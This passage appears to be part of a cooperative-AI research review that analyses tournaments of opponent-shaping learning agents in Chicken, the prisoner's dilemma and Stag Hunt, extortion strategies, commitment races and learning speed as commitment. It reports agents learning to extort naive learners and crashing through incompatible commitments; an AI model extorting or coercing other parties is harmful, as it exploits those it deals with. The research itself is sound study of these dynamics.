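M-FOS and SHAPER each earned about 3.9 points per round against the naive learner, close to the maximum of 4. Against each other they earned 0.06 and 0.26. Any round without a crash gives the two drivers 5 or 6 points in total, so they crashed in about 94% of rounds. In nine of the ten pairings among M-FOS, SHAPER, LOLA-OM, POLA-OM* and DUOS, the drivers crashed in at least three quarters of rounds. The exception was DUOS with LOLA-OM, where both earned about 2.5.

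M-FOS and SHAPER did little better against copies of themselves. Lee and colleagues report the self-play scores for Chicken on a scale from 0 for the worst entrant, SHAPER, to 1 for the best, DUOS. M-FOS scored 0.07, LOLA-OM 0.52 and the naive learner 0.85.

### The drivers who yielded

The naive learner came second by yielding. It earned just under 1 against both M-FOS and SHAPER, which is what a driver gets for swerving when the other goes straight. DUOS earned 0.11 and 0.07 against the same two opponents, almost a point less per round than it would have earned by yielding.

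Reciprocator also gave way most of the time. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes how its bonus works. The agent compares what it can expect to earn after the other's move with what it would expect if the other had behaved as usual. It adds the difference to a running balance and subtracts the effect of its own move on the other. The bonus is the previous balance multiplied by the effect of the agent's latest move on the other, so it is positive when the agent answers help with help or harm with harm.

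Reciprocator's rule rewards retaliation but did not produce more crashes, possibly because its formula measures harm relative to the other agent's usual behaviour. An opponent that always goes straight is behaving as usual, so it adds nothing to the running total of harm, and retaliation gradually brings that total down to zero. After that, only the ordinary payoffs matter, and they favour swerving. This explanation is tentative, because Lee and colleagues ran Reciprocator's released code instead of the published formula, which had failed their checks.

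The order at the top is fragile. The first four entrants are only 0.07 apart, and Reciprocator had help from seeing its opponents' policies and payoffs and from 2,048 unscored practice matches for each update. The ranking also depends on who else takes part. Before SHAPER joined, DUOS was first with 1.81, Reciprocator third and the naive learner fourth. Adding one more driver that went straight hurt DUOS more than the drivers that yielded.

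Lee and colleagues trained DUOS's update rule in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and entered it in Chicken without further training. Against copies of itself it earned 2.92 per round, close to the 3 that drivers get when both always swerve. Its refusal to swerve against M-FOS and SHAPER therefore came from its training in a game where giving way to a defector is a mistake.

Lee and colleagues also trained a version of the rule on Chicken itself, and this version yielded. In a field without SHAPER, it earned 0.98 against M-FOS, compared with 0.11 for the original rule, and it averaged 2.11 overall, compared with 1.81. Yet it placed third where the original had placed first, because the opponents it yielded to gained even more. M-FOS's average rose from 1.60 to 2.31.

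Yielding also made the rule easier to exploit. Lee and colleagues trained a new opponent against each version and compared its earnings with what tit-for-tat would have earned. The trained opponent earned 0.02 more against the stubborn rule and 0.89 more against the one that yielded. A learner that avoids crashes by giving way can therefore score higher and still be more vulnerable to opponents trained against it.

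### The same shapers in other games

Many of the same shapers also did badly together in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays each player 3 a round and mutual defection pays 1. The agents Lee and colleagues tested in this game included M-FOS, a second version of M-FOS that sees only moves, SHAPER, LOLA-OM, POLA-OM* and COALA-PG* (their reconstruction of another shaper with a memory). In 12 of the 15 pairings among these six, the two agents averaged less than 1.5 each. When M-FOS played SHAPER, M-FOS earned 1.42 a round and SHAPER earned 1.35, although each had earned more than 3.5 a round against the naive learner.

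Low scores in this game are weaker evidence of clashing stances than crashes are in Chicken, because two naive learners also drift into mutual defection even though neither is holding out for anything.

DUOS did better with copies of itself, earning 2.93 a round, and had the highest average in cross-play at 2.18. But it fell short of full cooperation with M-FOS, earning 1.73 while M-FOS earned 2.00.

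Training details can change the outcome between the same two algorithms. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against LOLA with two different optimisers, in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays -1 and mutual defection -2. With one optimiser, M-FOS exploited LOLA, scoring -0.73 to LOLA's -2.09, while with the other the two cooperated and scored -1.03 and -1.02.

In Stag Hunt, both leaders do best with the same outcome. Two players who both hunt the stag get 4 each, while a player who hunts hare against a stag hunter gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. M-FOS and SHAPER earned 3.97 each against one another, almost the maximum. Lee and colleagues had again trained both agents only against naive learners, but a leader's best policy in this game is to hunt the stag and get the other player to do the same, so two leaders following it don't conflict.

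Reciprocator finished last in Stag Hunt and DUOS fifth of seven, so their success in Chicken did not reflect a general ability to cooperate. The clash between M-FOS and SHAPER depended on the game as well as the agents, appearing where each agent's preferred outcome required the other to accept a lower payoff.

### Explaining the crashes

Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER crashed because they had trained only against naive learners and had mainly learned to exploit. The best support comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where M-FOS trained this way scored close to the bottom in self-play. After they added the gradual transition to self-play, M-FOS earned 2.99 a round, almost full cooperation. That comparison paired agents that had learned together, so it does not show that self-play training would help agents that had trained separately.

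Shapers trained against naive learners do not always clash with each other or with copies of themselves. Khan and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma on a grid, where the coins an agent collects determine how likely it is to cooperate in an interaction. SHAPER and M-FOS had again trained only against naive learners. Each earned about 16 per episode with a copy of itself, but when they met each other, SHAPER earned 7.3 and M-FOS 5.1. Two naive learners trained together earned 5.6 each. The Good Shepherd, which has a fixed policy, earned nothing with its copy but did very well with SHAPER, with scores of 20.2 and 28.6.

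In that game, two copies of a shaper could cooperate without having trained together, but two different shapers could not. This may be because copies share habits that happen to be compatible. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, show how much a shared convention can matter. They trained pairs of LOLA agents separately and then swapped partners, and the new pairs cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

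The new pairs often failed in a coordination game where both players must choose the same option to earn anything. One option pays 4 to one player and 1 to the other, which is the larger total. The other option pays 2 each, which is the more equal split. Some of the original pairs had settled on the first option and some on the second, so the new partners could disagree. This failure is more like Kokotajlo's two AIs with different ideas of fair bargaining than like two reckless drivers.

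Stastny and colleagues also built agents that can switch to the other agent's norm when they detect a disagreement. This restored much of the cooperation, but an agent that accepts either norm ends up following the one its inflexible partner prefers. The yielding version of DUOS faced the same trade-off in Chicken.

A lack of information does not fully explain why shapers failed to swerve. SHAPER has only its own observations to go on, but M-FOS received a description of its opponent's policy after every match. That description showed that the other driver was going straight, and M-FOS still did not swerve. Kokotajlo's agents give in once they learn of a rival's commitment. M-FOS had no incentive to learn that response, because the naive learners it trained against had always given way.

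The payoffs in the 2026 tournament also allowed a driver to crash many times and still do better than by yielding. A driver that crashes for k of the 50 matches and then wins the rest earns 4(50 - k) per round position, compared with 50 for yielding throughout, so fighting is worthwhile if the other gives up within 37 matches. In Lu and colleagues' game, fighting was worthwhile only if the other gave up after one update. This difference may help explain why M-FOS yielded to LOLA in 2022 but crashed into LOLA-OM in 2026. However, the training opponents also changed, and neither tournament varied the crash payoff alone.

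Some of the entrants were imperfect copies of the original methods. Lee and colleagues tested each one against published results before the tournament. M-FOS passed in Chicken. SHAPER fell slightly short in the prisoner's dilemma and had no published result in Chicken to compare with. COALA-PG* passed only one of its two tests. Lee and colleagues excluded two other shapers, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, because they could not reliably reproduce the published results for those methods. Including them might change the rankings, but it would not change the crashes between the agents that did play.

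### Clashes without a race

The tournaments provide good evidence that shapers can hold incompatible stances and keep crashing, but much less evidence that they rush to commit first. In the 2026 tournament, every learner updated on the same schedule, and no agent could bind itself earlier than another. M-FOS and SHAPER had each learned to go straight in training without encountering the other, so neither can have adopted that stance sooner to pre-empt the other.

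Lu and colleagues' experiment with openings comes closer to a commitment race, because M-FOS clearly gained by setting the first policy. But only M-FOS had this option, and LOLA could not respond by choosing earlier itself. The only pairing in which both agents had a learned opening was M-MAML against itself. Each M-MAML agent scored -0.15, and the two crashed in about 0.15% of play. Two naive learners each scored 0.

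## How mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two shapers that have each learned to extort can go on training against each other and move from a standoff to cooperation. An extortioner makes cooperation worthwhile for its victim, so when two extortioners meet, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more.

### The arithmetic of extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. In Hutter's prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives each player 10, the extortionate version of this relation is

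own payoff - 10 = χ × (other's payoff - 10)

The extortion factor is written χ (chi). If χ is 3, the extortioner's surplus over 10 is always three times the victim's.

A simple policy achieves this. A formula in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) implies that an extortioner with χ = 3 cooperates 60% of the time after the other player has cooperated, and never after the other has defected. In these payoffs, each act of cooperation gives the other player 30 and costs the cooperator 10. If the victim cooperates in a share v of all rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a share 0.6v. The victim's surplus is then 30 × 0.6v - 10v = 8v, and the extortioner's is 30v - 10 × 0.6v = 24v. The extortioner's surplus is three times the victim's for any v, and both rise with v. The victim does best by always cooperating, which earns it 18 and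 the extortioner 34.

A naive learner facing this policy therefore learns to cooperate, although in a single round its gradient would point towards defection. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against an extortioner with χ = 5, using a different payoff table. The learner reached full cooperation in every run, but they did not prove that it always would.

An extortioner can demand only so much, because the victim needs some reason to cooperate. Raising χ from 3 to 10 would cut a full cooperator's payoff from 18 to 12.6 but raise the extortioner's by only 1.8.

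### When both players extort

Two extortioners with χ = 3 can each have three times the other's surplus only if both surpluses are zero, so each gets 10. Any cooperation between them dies out because each reciprocates only 60% of the other's cooperative moves, which leaves less than 1% of the cooperation after ten rounds.

If the only options were to extort or to cooperate unconditionally, the long-run payoffs would be:

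| | Always cooperate | Extort (χ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30, 30 | 18, 34 |
| Extort (χ = 3) | 34, 18 | 10, 10 |

This has the structure of Chicken, because each player wants to extort if the other yields and to yield if the other extorts. So when players in a prisoner's dilemma choose between whole policies instead of single moves, the game can produce the kind of clash that matters for commitment races.

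But players in a repeated game can also concede gradually. Suppose two extortioners are stuck at a payoff of 10 each, and one begins to cooperate 10% of the time after the other has defected, with the rest of its policy unchanged. By direct calculation, its payoff rises to 11.1 and the other's to 13.4. If both make this change, each gets 14. A player that changes alone gains less than its opponent, so each would prefer the other to go first, but each still gains by going first itself.

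Softening can go too far, however. With these payoffs, a player gains by cooperating only if the other player's chance of cooperating in return is at least 33 percentage points higher after cooperation than after defection. A player that forgives defection more readily than this allows gives a learning opponent a reason to defect again.

### Training two extortioners against each other

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, tested what happens when extortioners keep learning. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1 a round and mutual defection pays 0. Each policy had five probabilities, which let them calculate gradients exactly.

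They first trained shapers against naive learners, scoring each shaper on its payoff over the whole of its opponent's learning. The shapers learned to extort, even when they started out always defecting. Their policies, unlike random ones, closely matched the family of extortion strategies that Press and Dyson had described.

Meulemans and colleagues next trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both moved to cooperation. The experiment's setup helps explain why. A shaper's gradient included the effect of its policy on a naive learner's future updates, but against another shaper it followed the ordinary gradient of its own payoff, with the other's policy held fixed. Each extortioner therefore learned from the other much as a naive learner would, and increased its payoff by cooperating more.

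Each of these agents had learned a policy that demanded the larger share, and each abandoned it when further training made doing so profitable. This is good evidence that a clash between extortionate policies can end, but only if the agents can still revise those policies. M-FOS and SHAPER could not revise theirs in the 2026 tournament, because their training had ended before they met.

### Why the shapers needed naive learners

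In the same game, groups made up only of shapers stayed in mutual defection, whereas groups that mixed shapers with naive learners reached cooperation. The all-shaper result differs from the experiment with two extortioners because the starting point was different. An extortioner rewards cooperation a little, but an agent that always defects does not reward it at all, so two constant defectors have no gradient toward cooperation.

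Adding naive learners to the group provides the missing gradient. Meulemans and colleagues examined shapers that start from unconditional defection in such a mixed group. The gradient can move only one of the shaper's five cooperation probabilities, the one that applies after a round in which the shaper defected and the other agent cooperated. Raising it is the first step from defection to extortion, because it rewards naive learners for cooperating, which later benefits the shaper.

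Once the shapers extort, their matches with each other have the opposite effect and push them towards cooperation. Training in a mixed group combines the two influences, and in these experiments the shapers learned to cooperate fully with each other. Their policies differed slightly from tit-for-tat, because a shaper could gain by departing from it to shape naive learners faster.

Hilbe and colleagues had found a similar path to cooperation in evolving populations, where successful strategies spread by imitation. A population that always defects can stay that way for a long time. Extortioners can drift into it because they do no worse than the defectors around them. They can then give way to win-stay, lose-shift, a cooperative strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. In large populations, extortion helped cooperation emerge but was never the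 most common strategy.

Meulemans and colleagues repeated the mixed-group experiment with neural networks that remember earlier episodes. Three quarters of the opponents were naive learners, and the networks had to infer each opponent's type from its play. Agents trained with COALA-PG, the team's method, cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners. When the group had no naive learners, the COALA-PG agents did not cooperate.

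A mixed group alone did not produce cooperation. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same networks with the M-FOS update, the whole group ended up defecting. The naive learners updated on batches of 16 parallel games, so each game had only a small effect on what they learned. The M-FOS update gave the current episode's payoff 16 times too much weight relative to that effect, which removed the incentive to shape the naive learners.

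The same team also tried a clean-up game on a small grid. Apples grow only if the nearby river is clean enough, but cleaning takes time away from picking apples. A player can also zap the other, which usually freezes it for five steps. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more cleaning. After training in a mixed group, the COALA-PG agents divided the work more fairly among themselves and zapped less than agents trained with the other methods. This is some evidence that the effect extends beyond a two-move game, although clean-up is also a dilemma about sharing the burden of cooperation.

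### How looking further ahead brings the standoff back

The same account explains when LOLA cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues used a version that simulates several naive learning steps by the other agent, starting from that agent's actual policy. After a few steps, the simulated opponent still resembles the real one, so a LOLA agent facing an extortioner learns that cooperating is in its interest. It also has an incentive to shape the other agent, and under both influences the two agents came to cooperate.

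After many simulated steps, the imagined opponent is very different from the real one. It has become a naive learner that has already given in. The LOLA agent then optimises against this compliant opponent, and its update reflects almost nothing of the real opponent's extortion.

With 20 look-ahead steps, both LOLA agents ended with low payoffs because each was trying to extort the other. To check whether they had simply learned to defect, Meulemans and colleagues froze one of the final policies and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the learner into unfair cooperation.

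Adding the ordinary gradient back into the update improved the result. At 20 steps, Meulemans and colleagues gave the ordinary gradient 60% of the weight and LOLA's gradient 40%. The agent needs to respond to its actual opponent, much as it does in Chicken, where LOLA drivers refuse to swerve at high look-ahead rates because each wrongly predicts that the other will concede.

### Agents that adapt during a game

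In the experiments so far, naive learners and shapers were separate kinds of agent. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without this division. They trained sequence models, which are neural networks that choose each move based on the whole history of the game. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, each with five probabilities of cooperating. A game lasted 100 rounds, and the agents weren't told which kind of opponent they had.

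Agents trained this way came to cooperate with each other under two learning algorithms. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method. The other, which Weis and colleagues introduced, trains a model to predict the course of the game and favours moves with high predicted rewards.

To find out why, Weis and colleagues went through the process one stage at a time with the prediction-based agents:

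1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify an opponent from its moves and switch to a best response within the same game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using the frozen agent's habit of adapting to push it into unfair cooperation.
3. They took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. The two became more cooperative, both over the course of a game and from one stage of training to the next.

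An agent that adapts during a game behaves like a naive learner on a short timescale, even though its network's weights stay fixed during the game, and this makes it vulnerable to extortion. Its weights change more slowly, over the course of training, which lets it learn to extort others. When both agents can extort and be extorted, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

Two further experiments each removed part of the setup, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies, so the agents had no need to learn how to adapt. In the other, they kept those strategies but told each agent at the start whom it was playing. The agent then didn't have to learn about its opponent from the opponent's moves, so an extortioner had less learning to exploit.

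The second of these results seems to conflict with Kokotajlo's argument that ignorance leads agents to make harmful commitments. Here, the agents stayed responsive when they did not know their opponent, and both did worse when they had information about its identity. But the two kinds of ignorance differ, because Kokotajlo's agents commit before they learn about each other, whereas these agents were uncertain at first and then learned from play.

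The result was less stable with A2C. Two A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Excessive forgiveness could also be a cause, since an agent that cooperates too readily after a defection removes the other's reason to cooperate. They did not test for this.

### How far the result reaches

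The evidence is still narrow. Both sets of experiments come largely from one team at Google, and they all use the prisoner's dilemma except for the clean-up game.

Lee and colleagues independently tried to reproduce part of the work, but could not reproduce the cooperation in mixed groups. They built their own version of COALA-PG because its developers had released no code. Like the original, it learned to exploit naive learners, and it scored well above the pass mark on that test. On the test of cooperation in mixed groups, it scored 0.035, below the minimum of 0.5 that Lee and colleagues had set. A second attempt with the original number of optimiser steps also failed.

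This failure lowers confidence in the neural-network version of the result, though an error in the reconstruction could also explain it. The failure does not affect the exact calculations with five-probability policies, which Lee and colleagues did not try to repeat, or the later experiments by Weis and colleagues.

DUOS trained partly against naive learners and cooperated in self-play, but this is little independent evidence that self-interested extortioners would learn to cooperate on their own. When DUOS trained against a copy of itself, each copy's reward was the average of the two payoffs, which gave both a direct incentive to cooperate.

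The Google team did not test Chicken, and the mechanism may work differently there. In a single round of Chicken, following the ordinary gradient ends a crash but normally leaves one driver with 40 and the other with 0. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an extortioner's partner can soften its policy without giving up the ability to punish. Repeated Chicken also allows conditional policies, so mutual swerving is possible, but whether two extortionate drivers would learn it is an open question.

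A player also loses more by resisting extortion in Chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that answers extortion with constant defection still gets the 10 it could have secured on its own, and gives up only the 8 it would have gained by yielding. In Chicken, a driver that refuses to swerve for an opponent who always goes straight gets -30, when swerving would have guaranteed at least 0.

### Resistance that rewards fairness

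Yielding is the best response to an extortioner that never changes its policy. If the extortioner is still learning, its victim may do better by refusing. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for fixed policies that make an extortioner earn less the more it demands. They call these policies "unbending".

One kind of unbending policy is surprisingly generous. It accepts more than its share of any loss relative to full cooperation, according to the relation

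own payoff - 30 = 2 × (other's payoff - 30)

The factor of 2 is one choice among many. With Hutter's payoffs, a player can enforce this relation by always cooperating after the other cooperates and cooperating with probability 2/7 after the other defects. Against an extortioner, both players' relations must hold at once, which determines the two payoffs. The table compares this resister with a player that yields by always cooperating.

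| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner vs yielder | Yielder | Extortioner vs resister | Resister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 32.9 | 21.4 | 23.3 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 34 | 18 | 22 | 14 |
| 10 | 35.8 | 12.6 | 20.5 | 11.1 |

An extortioner gains by raising χ against a yielder but loses by raising it against the resister. If it adjusts χ to increase its own payoff, it will therefore lower χ to 1 against the resister, and both players will get 30. At χ = 3, the resister gets 4 less per round by resisting than it would by yielding, and the extortioner gets 12 less.

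Constant defection does not have this effect. It limits an extortioner to a payoff of 10 at every value of χ, so the extortioner has no reason to lower its demand. A stubborn player gets a better deal only if its policy rewards the other side for becoming fairer.

Some unbending policies work only from certain starting points. A companion paper, *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023), lets the learner choose any policy that responds to the other player's last move. One of the unbending policies studied there has a threshold, which is 20% with Hutter's payoffs. Suppose the learner never cooperates after a defection. It moves towards tit-for-tat if it starts out cooperating more than 20% of the time after the other player cooperates, but drifts into always defecting if it starts below that. It then earns 22.9 a round instead of the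 30 it could have earned, and small improvements do not lead it out. The generous kind of resister steers such learners to cooperation from any starting point.

Two generous resisters also do well against each other. Both of their relations are satisfied at 30 each, so neither has to give way. Stubborn players therefore clash only when their demands are incompatible. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, an equal split is the obvious fair outcome. Kokotajlo's two AIs have different bargaining solutions, so they would not agree on which outcome to hold out for, and each could regard the other as the extortioner.

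Whether resisting is better than yielding also depends on how soon the extortioner relents. Suppose it keeps χ at 3 for part of the game and then switches to fair play. An agent that resists gets 14 before the switch and 30 after it, while one that yields gets 18 throughout, so resisting is better if the switch happens within the first three quarters of the game. In Chicken, a driver that holds out gets -30 until both drivers start to swerve and 30 afterward, so it does better than a driver that always yields only if that change happens within the first half.

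If the extortioner never relents, the resister loses 4 a round. Press and Dyson describe an extortioner that has fixed its policy and "gone to lunch", against which resistance is futile. There is similar evidence from experiments with people. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer programs, and the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the game was long and the subjects knew they were playing a machine. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

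Chen and Fu also let both sides adapt, at different speeds. The unbending player could learn quickly and still bring about fairness, as long as it stayed somewhat unbending. If it adapts so fast that it stops being unbending while the extortioner barely changes, this becomes the case Press and Dyson studied, in which the victim learns to yield.

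## Whether fast or slow learning works as a commitment

A learner that adapts slowly keeps its position for longer, which gives the other learner time to yield, while one that adapts quickly can take up a strong position before the other reaches one. Either speed could partly serve as a commitment, and in Chicken each wins from some starting points.

### Three kinds of speed

An agent with a high learning rate δ changes its own policy a lot at each step, and updating more often has much the same effect. A shaper with a high look-ahead rate η expects the other agent to change a lot, whatever the shaper's own learning rate. With an early first move, an agent's policy influences the other agent before that agent has made any choice, as when M-FOS beat LOLA by setting its own opening.

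A driver in Chicken who throws out the steering wheel moves early and then has a learning rate of zero. A high learning rate weakens commitment, because a fast learner soon abandons a stance that lowers its payoff. Hutter treats both δ and η as choices people make when deploying a learning agent, but kept δ at 1 when comparing those choices in Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, so the evidence on learning rates comes mostly from theory.

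### Why a much slower learner can lead

If B updates a thousand times for each update by A, B has time to settle on its best response to A's current strategy before A updates again. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) analyses learners of this kind. A Stackelberg game has a leader and a follower, and A becomes the leader as the ratio of its learning rate to B's approaches zero.

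But slow learning alone is not enough. The leader in that analysis uses a gradient with an extra term that measures how B's best response will shift when A changes its policy. Naive learners lack this term, and LOLA approximates it by looking one step ahead (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*).

A small game from Garrido-Merchán shows why the term matters. The leader's payoff comes first.

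| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The leader always gets 1 more from Top than from Bottom, so without commitment the leader plays Top, the follower responds with Left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to playing Top just under half the time, the follower prefers Right, and the leader gets almost 3.5.

A naive learner in the leader's position would not stay there. By direct calculation, its gradient always points towards Top, however small its learning rate. If it starts by playing Top less than half the time, it earns at least 3 until that share reaches half, and then its payoff falls to 2. A lower learning rate delays this drop but does not prevent it.

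A slow player can also get the benefit of the missing term by trial and error. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied a game between an organisation that trains a predictive model and people who change their behaviour to get more favourable predictions, such as spammers trying to get past a filter. The slower side makes one small change, waits while the faster side updates many times, and then measures its loss. They proved that, under certain conditions on the two sides' losses, play approaches the outcome in which the slower side leads. A company that retrains its spam filter every few hours can therefore end up following spammers who change their emails once a week.

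The organisation may prefer to follow. In one of their examples, people can shift their data by up to 2 units to raise the value that a linear regression predicts for them. If the true relationship has strength 1, the organisation's avoidable loss is 0.4 when it leads and 0.25 when it follows. The people gain 0.4 as followers and 0.5 as leaders. When they lead, they shift their data by only 1 unit, because a larger shift would make the model put less weight on that data. Both sides do better when the people lead, so neither has a reason to race for the lead, whereas in Chicken both drivers want it.

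A leader also needs to know how long to wait. In *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (2023), the leader holds its strategy fixed for scheduled periods so that the follower can adapt. The leader can plan for the slowest plausible follower, so it doesn't need to know exactly how fast the follower adapts.

### Two naive learners at different speeds

Neither driver in the next calculation has the leader's extra term. It is a direct calculation from Hutter's payoffs for a single round of Chicken, not an experiment. Let p and q be the probabilities that A and B go straight, and let δ_A and δ_B be their learning rates. For small steps, the probabilities change at the rates

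dp/dt = δ_A(10 - 40q)

dq/dt = δ_B(10 - 40p)

As before, each driver grows bolder only while the other goes straight less than a quarter of the time. Now take the quantity

(p - ¼)²/δ_A - (q - ¼)²/δ_B

Its first part changes at the rate 2(p - ¼)(10 - 40q), which equals -80(p - ¼)(q - ¼). The second part changes at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant as long as both probabilities are between 0 and 1.

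This constant determines who wins. A ends up going straight if (p - ¼)/√δ_A is larger than (q - ¼)/√δ_B at the start, and B does if it is smaller. When the two drivers start with the same policy, the result depends on which side of a quarter they start:

- From equal policies below a quarter, the faster learner ends up going straight.
- From equal policies above a quarter, the slower learner does.

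The faster learner wins when both agents start out mostly swerving, but the slower learner wins when both start out mostly going straight. Suppose A learns four times as fast as B. If both start by going straight 10% of the time, both initially do so more often, but A reaches 25% when B has only reached 12%. From then on B does better by swerving, so it backs down and A wins. If both start at 90%, both initially go straight less often. A has fallen to 25% by the time B has fallen to 81%, and B then has a reason to go straight more often, so B wins.

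These two results don't depend on the exact form of the update. Learners that adjust log-odds, as Hutter's do, conserve a different quantity, but the same driver wins when both start with equal policies.

The payoffs set the dividing line at a quarter, and a worse crash lowers it. The table compares three versions of Chicken from earlier sections, again by direct calculation for a single round. It gives the slower learner's chance of winning if each driver's starting probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

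| Version of Chicken | Dividing line | Slower learner wins, 4 times slower | Slower learner wins, far slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues (crash costs 100) | 1% | 74.5% | 99% |
| Hutter | 25% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Lee and colleagues (mild crash) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column also shows how a slow naive learner falls short of a true leader. In Hutter's game, a leader would always go straight and win. A very slow naive learner wins only if it starts above 25%. Below that, the fast learner goes straight first and the slow one gradually yields.

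A slow learner also loses more points against a driver that never yields. A naive learner that starts out always going straight needs 1/(30δ) steps to learn to swerve, and by then it has lost 1/(2δ) points compared with swerving from the start. That is 500 points at δ = 0.001, and halving the learning rate doubles the loss.

When two naive learners start in conflict, the ratio of their learning rates determines who wins, and the absolute rates determine how long they keep crashing. If both deployers cut their learner's rate to a tenth, the same driver wins after ten times as many steps. So each side may want to be the slower one, while both lose from slowing down together. This is close to a commitment race, except that a designer who doesn't know whether play will start in peace or in conflict doesn't know whether a lower rate will help.

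### The Red King

In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) had already argued that when two species benefit each other, the one that evolves more slowly is likely to get more than its share of the benefits. In their explanation, slow evolution "ties the hands" of a species and so lets it commit to threats. In contests between parasites and hosts, by contrast, faster evolution usually helps, which biologists call the Red Queen effect.

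Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, restate the model as a game in which each population can insist on its preferred arrangement or give way. If only one insists, it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing, and if both give way, each gets k. The slower population wins from more starting points when k is above 1, and the faster one does when k is below 1.

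Bergstrom and Lachmann's condition matches the one for learning drivers. Insisting is the better choice as long as the share of the other population that insists is below (2 - k)/(3 - k), and this threshold is below one half exactly when k is above 1. Hutter's threshold of a quarter corresponds to k = 5/3, well inside the range where slowness helps.

Later work found that the advantage is easy to reverse. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) compared two species, one evolving eight times faster than the other. In a two-player game, the slower species won from most starting points. The faster species won from most starting points in a 20-player game where one generous individual was enough to produce the benefit. With so many possible volunteers, selfishness is the better strategy until about 94% of the other species is selfish. Both species therefore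 become more selfish from most starting points, and the faster one reaches that level first. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) found that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also shift the advantage from one species to the other.

Chance also affects whether slow evolution is an advantage. Veller and colleagues simulated populations of 50 with random births, deaths and mutations. With k = 3/2, slower evolution was an advantage during the first 50 generations, as Bergstrom and Lachmann had found. After 50,000 generations, the starting point no longer mattered. A population that evolved slowly because natural selection acted on it weakly was then at a disadvantage, while slowness due to long generations or rare mutations made almost no difference.

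The reversal happens because a population at its preferred outcome loses little by giving way, only 0.5 when k is 3/2. Selection against giving way is therefore weak, so the population can drift into generosity, and the other population then starts to insist. Chicken has the same asymmetry. The winning driver loses 10 by mistakenly swerving, while the losing driver loses 30 by mistakenly going straight, so random errors are more likely to dislodge the winner. It is uncertain how far this applies to learning agents, since a lower learning rate shrinks the effects of both random errors and payoffs. Veller and colleagues also found that the reversal can take impractically long in large populations under strong selection.

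A slow species can do even better when its partners adapt to it individually. In *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, Frean and Abraham (2003) modelled hosts that each carry their own population of fast-evolving symbionts. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other side's by 4. A host can therefore get full cooperation from its symbionts by returning just over a quarter of the help it receives. The host then gets about 3.75 and the symbiont barely more than nothing. If both cooperated fully, each would get 3.

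In Frean and Abraham's simulations, symbionts went through 25 generations for each replacement of a single host, and most hosts evolved towards this miserly policy. The symbionts' average payoff fell to less than a tenth of the hosts'. This resembles extortion of a naive learner. The host is closer to a true leader than a slow naive learner is, because its success depends on how its own symbionts have adapted to it, so natural selection favours policies that shape the symbionts to the host's benefit.

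### When a player might never yield

No player in the models so far considers whether its opponent will ever back down. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) models opponents who do. One long-lived player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all earlier play. The opponents believe there is some chance, possibly tiny, that the long-lived player is a committed type who always plays the fixed action that a leader would choose. If the long-lived player is patient enough, it gets at least close to the leader's payoff in every equilibrium.

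A short proof in Wolitzky (2024), *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, limits how long opponents can remain in doubt. It applies to Hutter's Chicken, where an opponent goes straight only if it thinks the chance of the long-lived driver going straight is at most a quarter. If that driver goes straight anyway, the next opponent must at least quadruple its estimate that the driver is committed. If the estimate starts at 0.1%, it rises to at least 0.4%, 1.6%, 6.4% and then 25.6%, at which point opponents swerve. The driver therefore crashes at most four times, losing at most 120 points, and then earns 40 a round.

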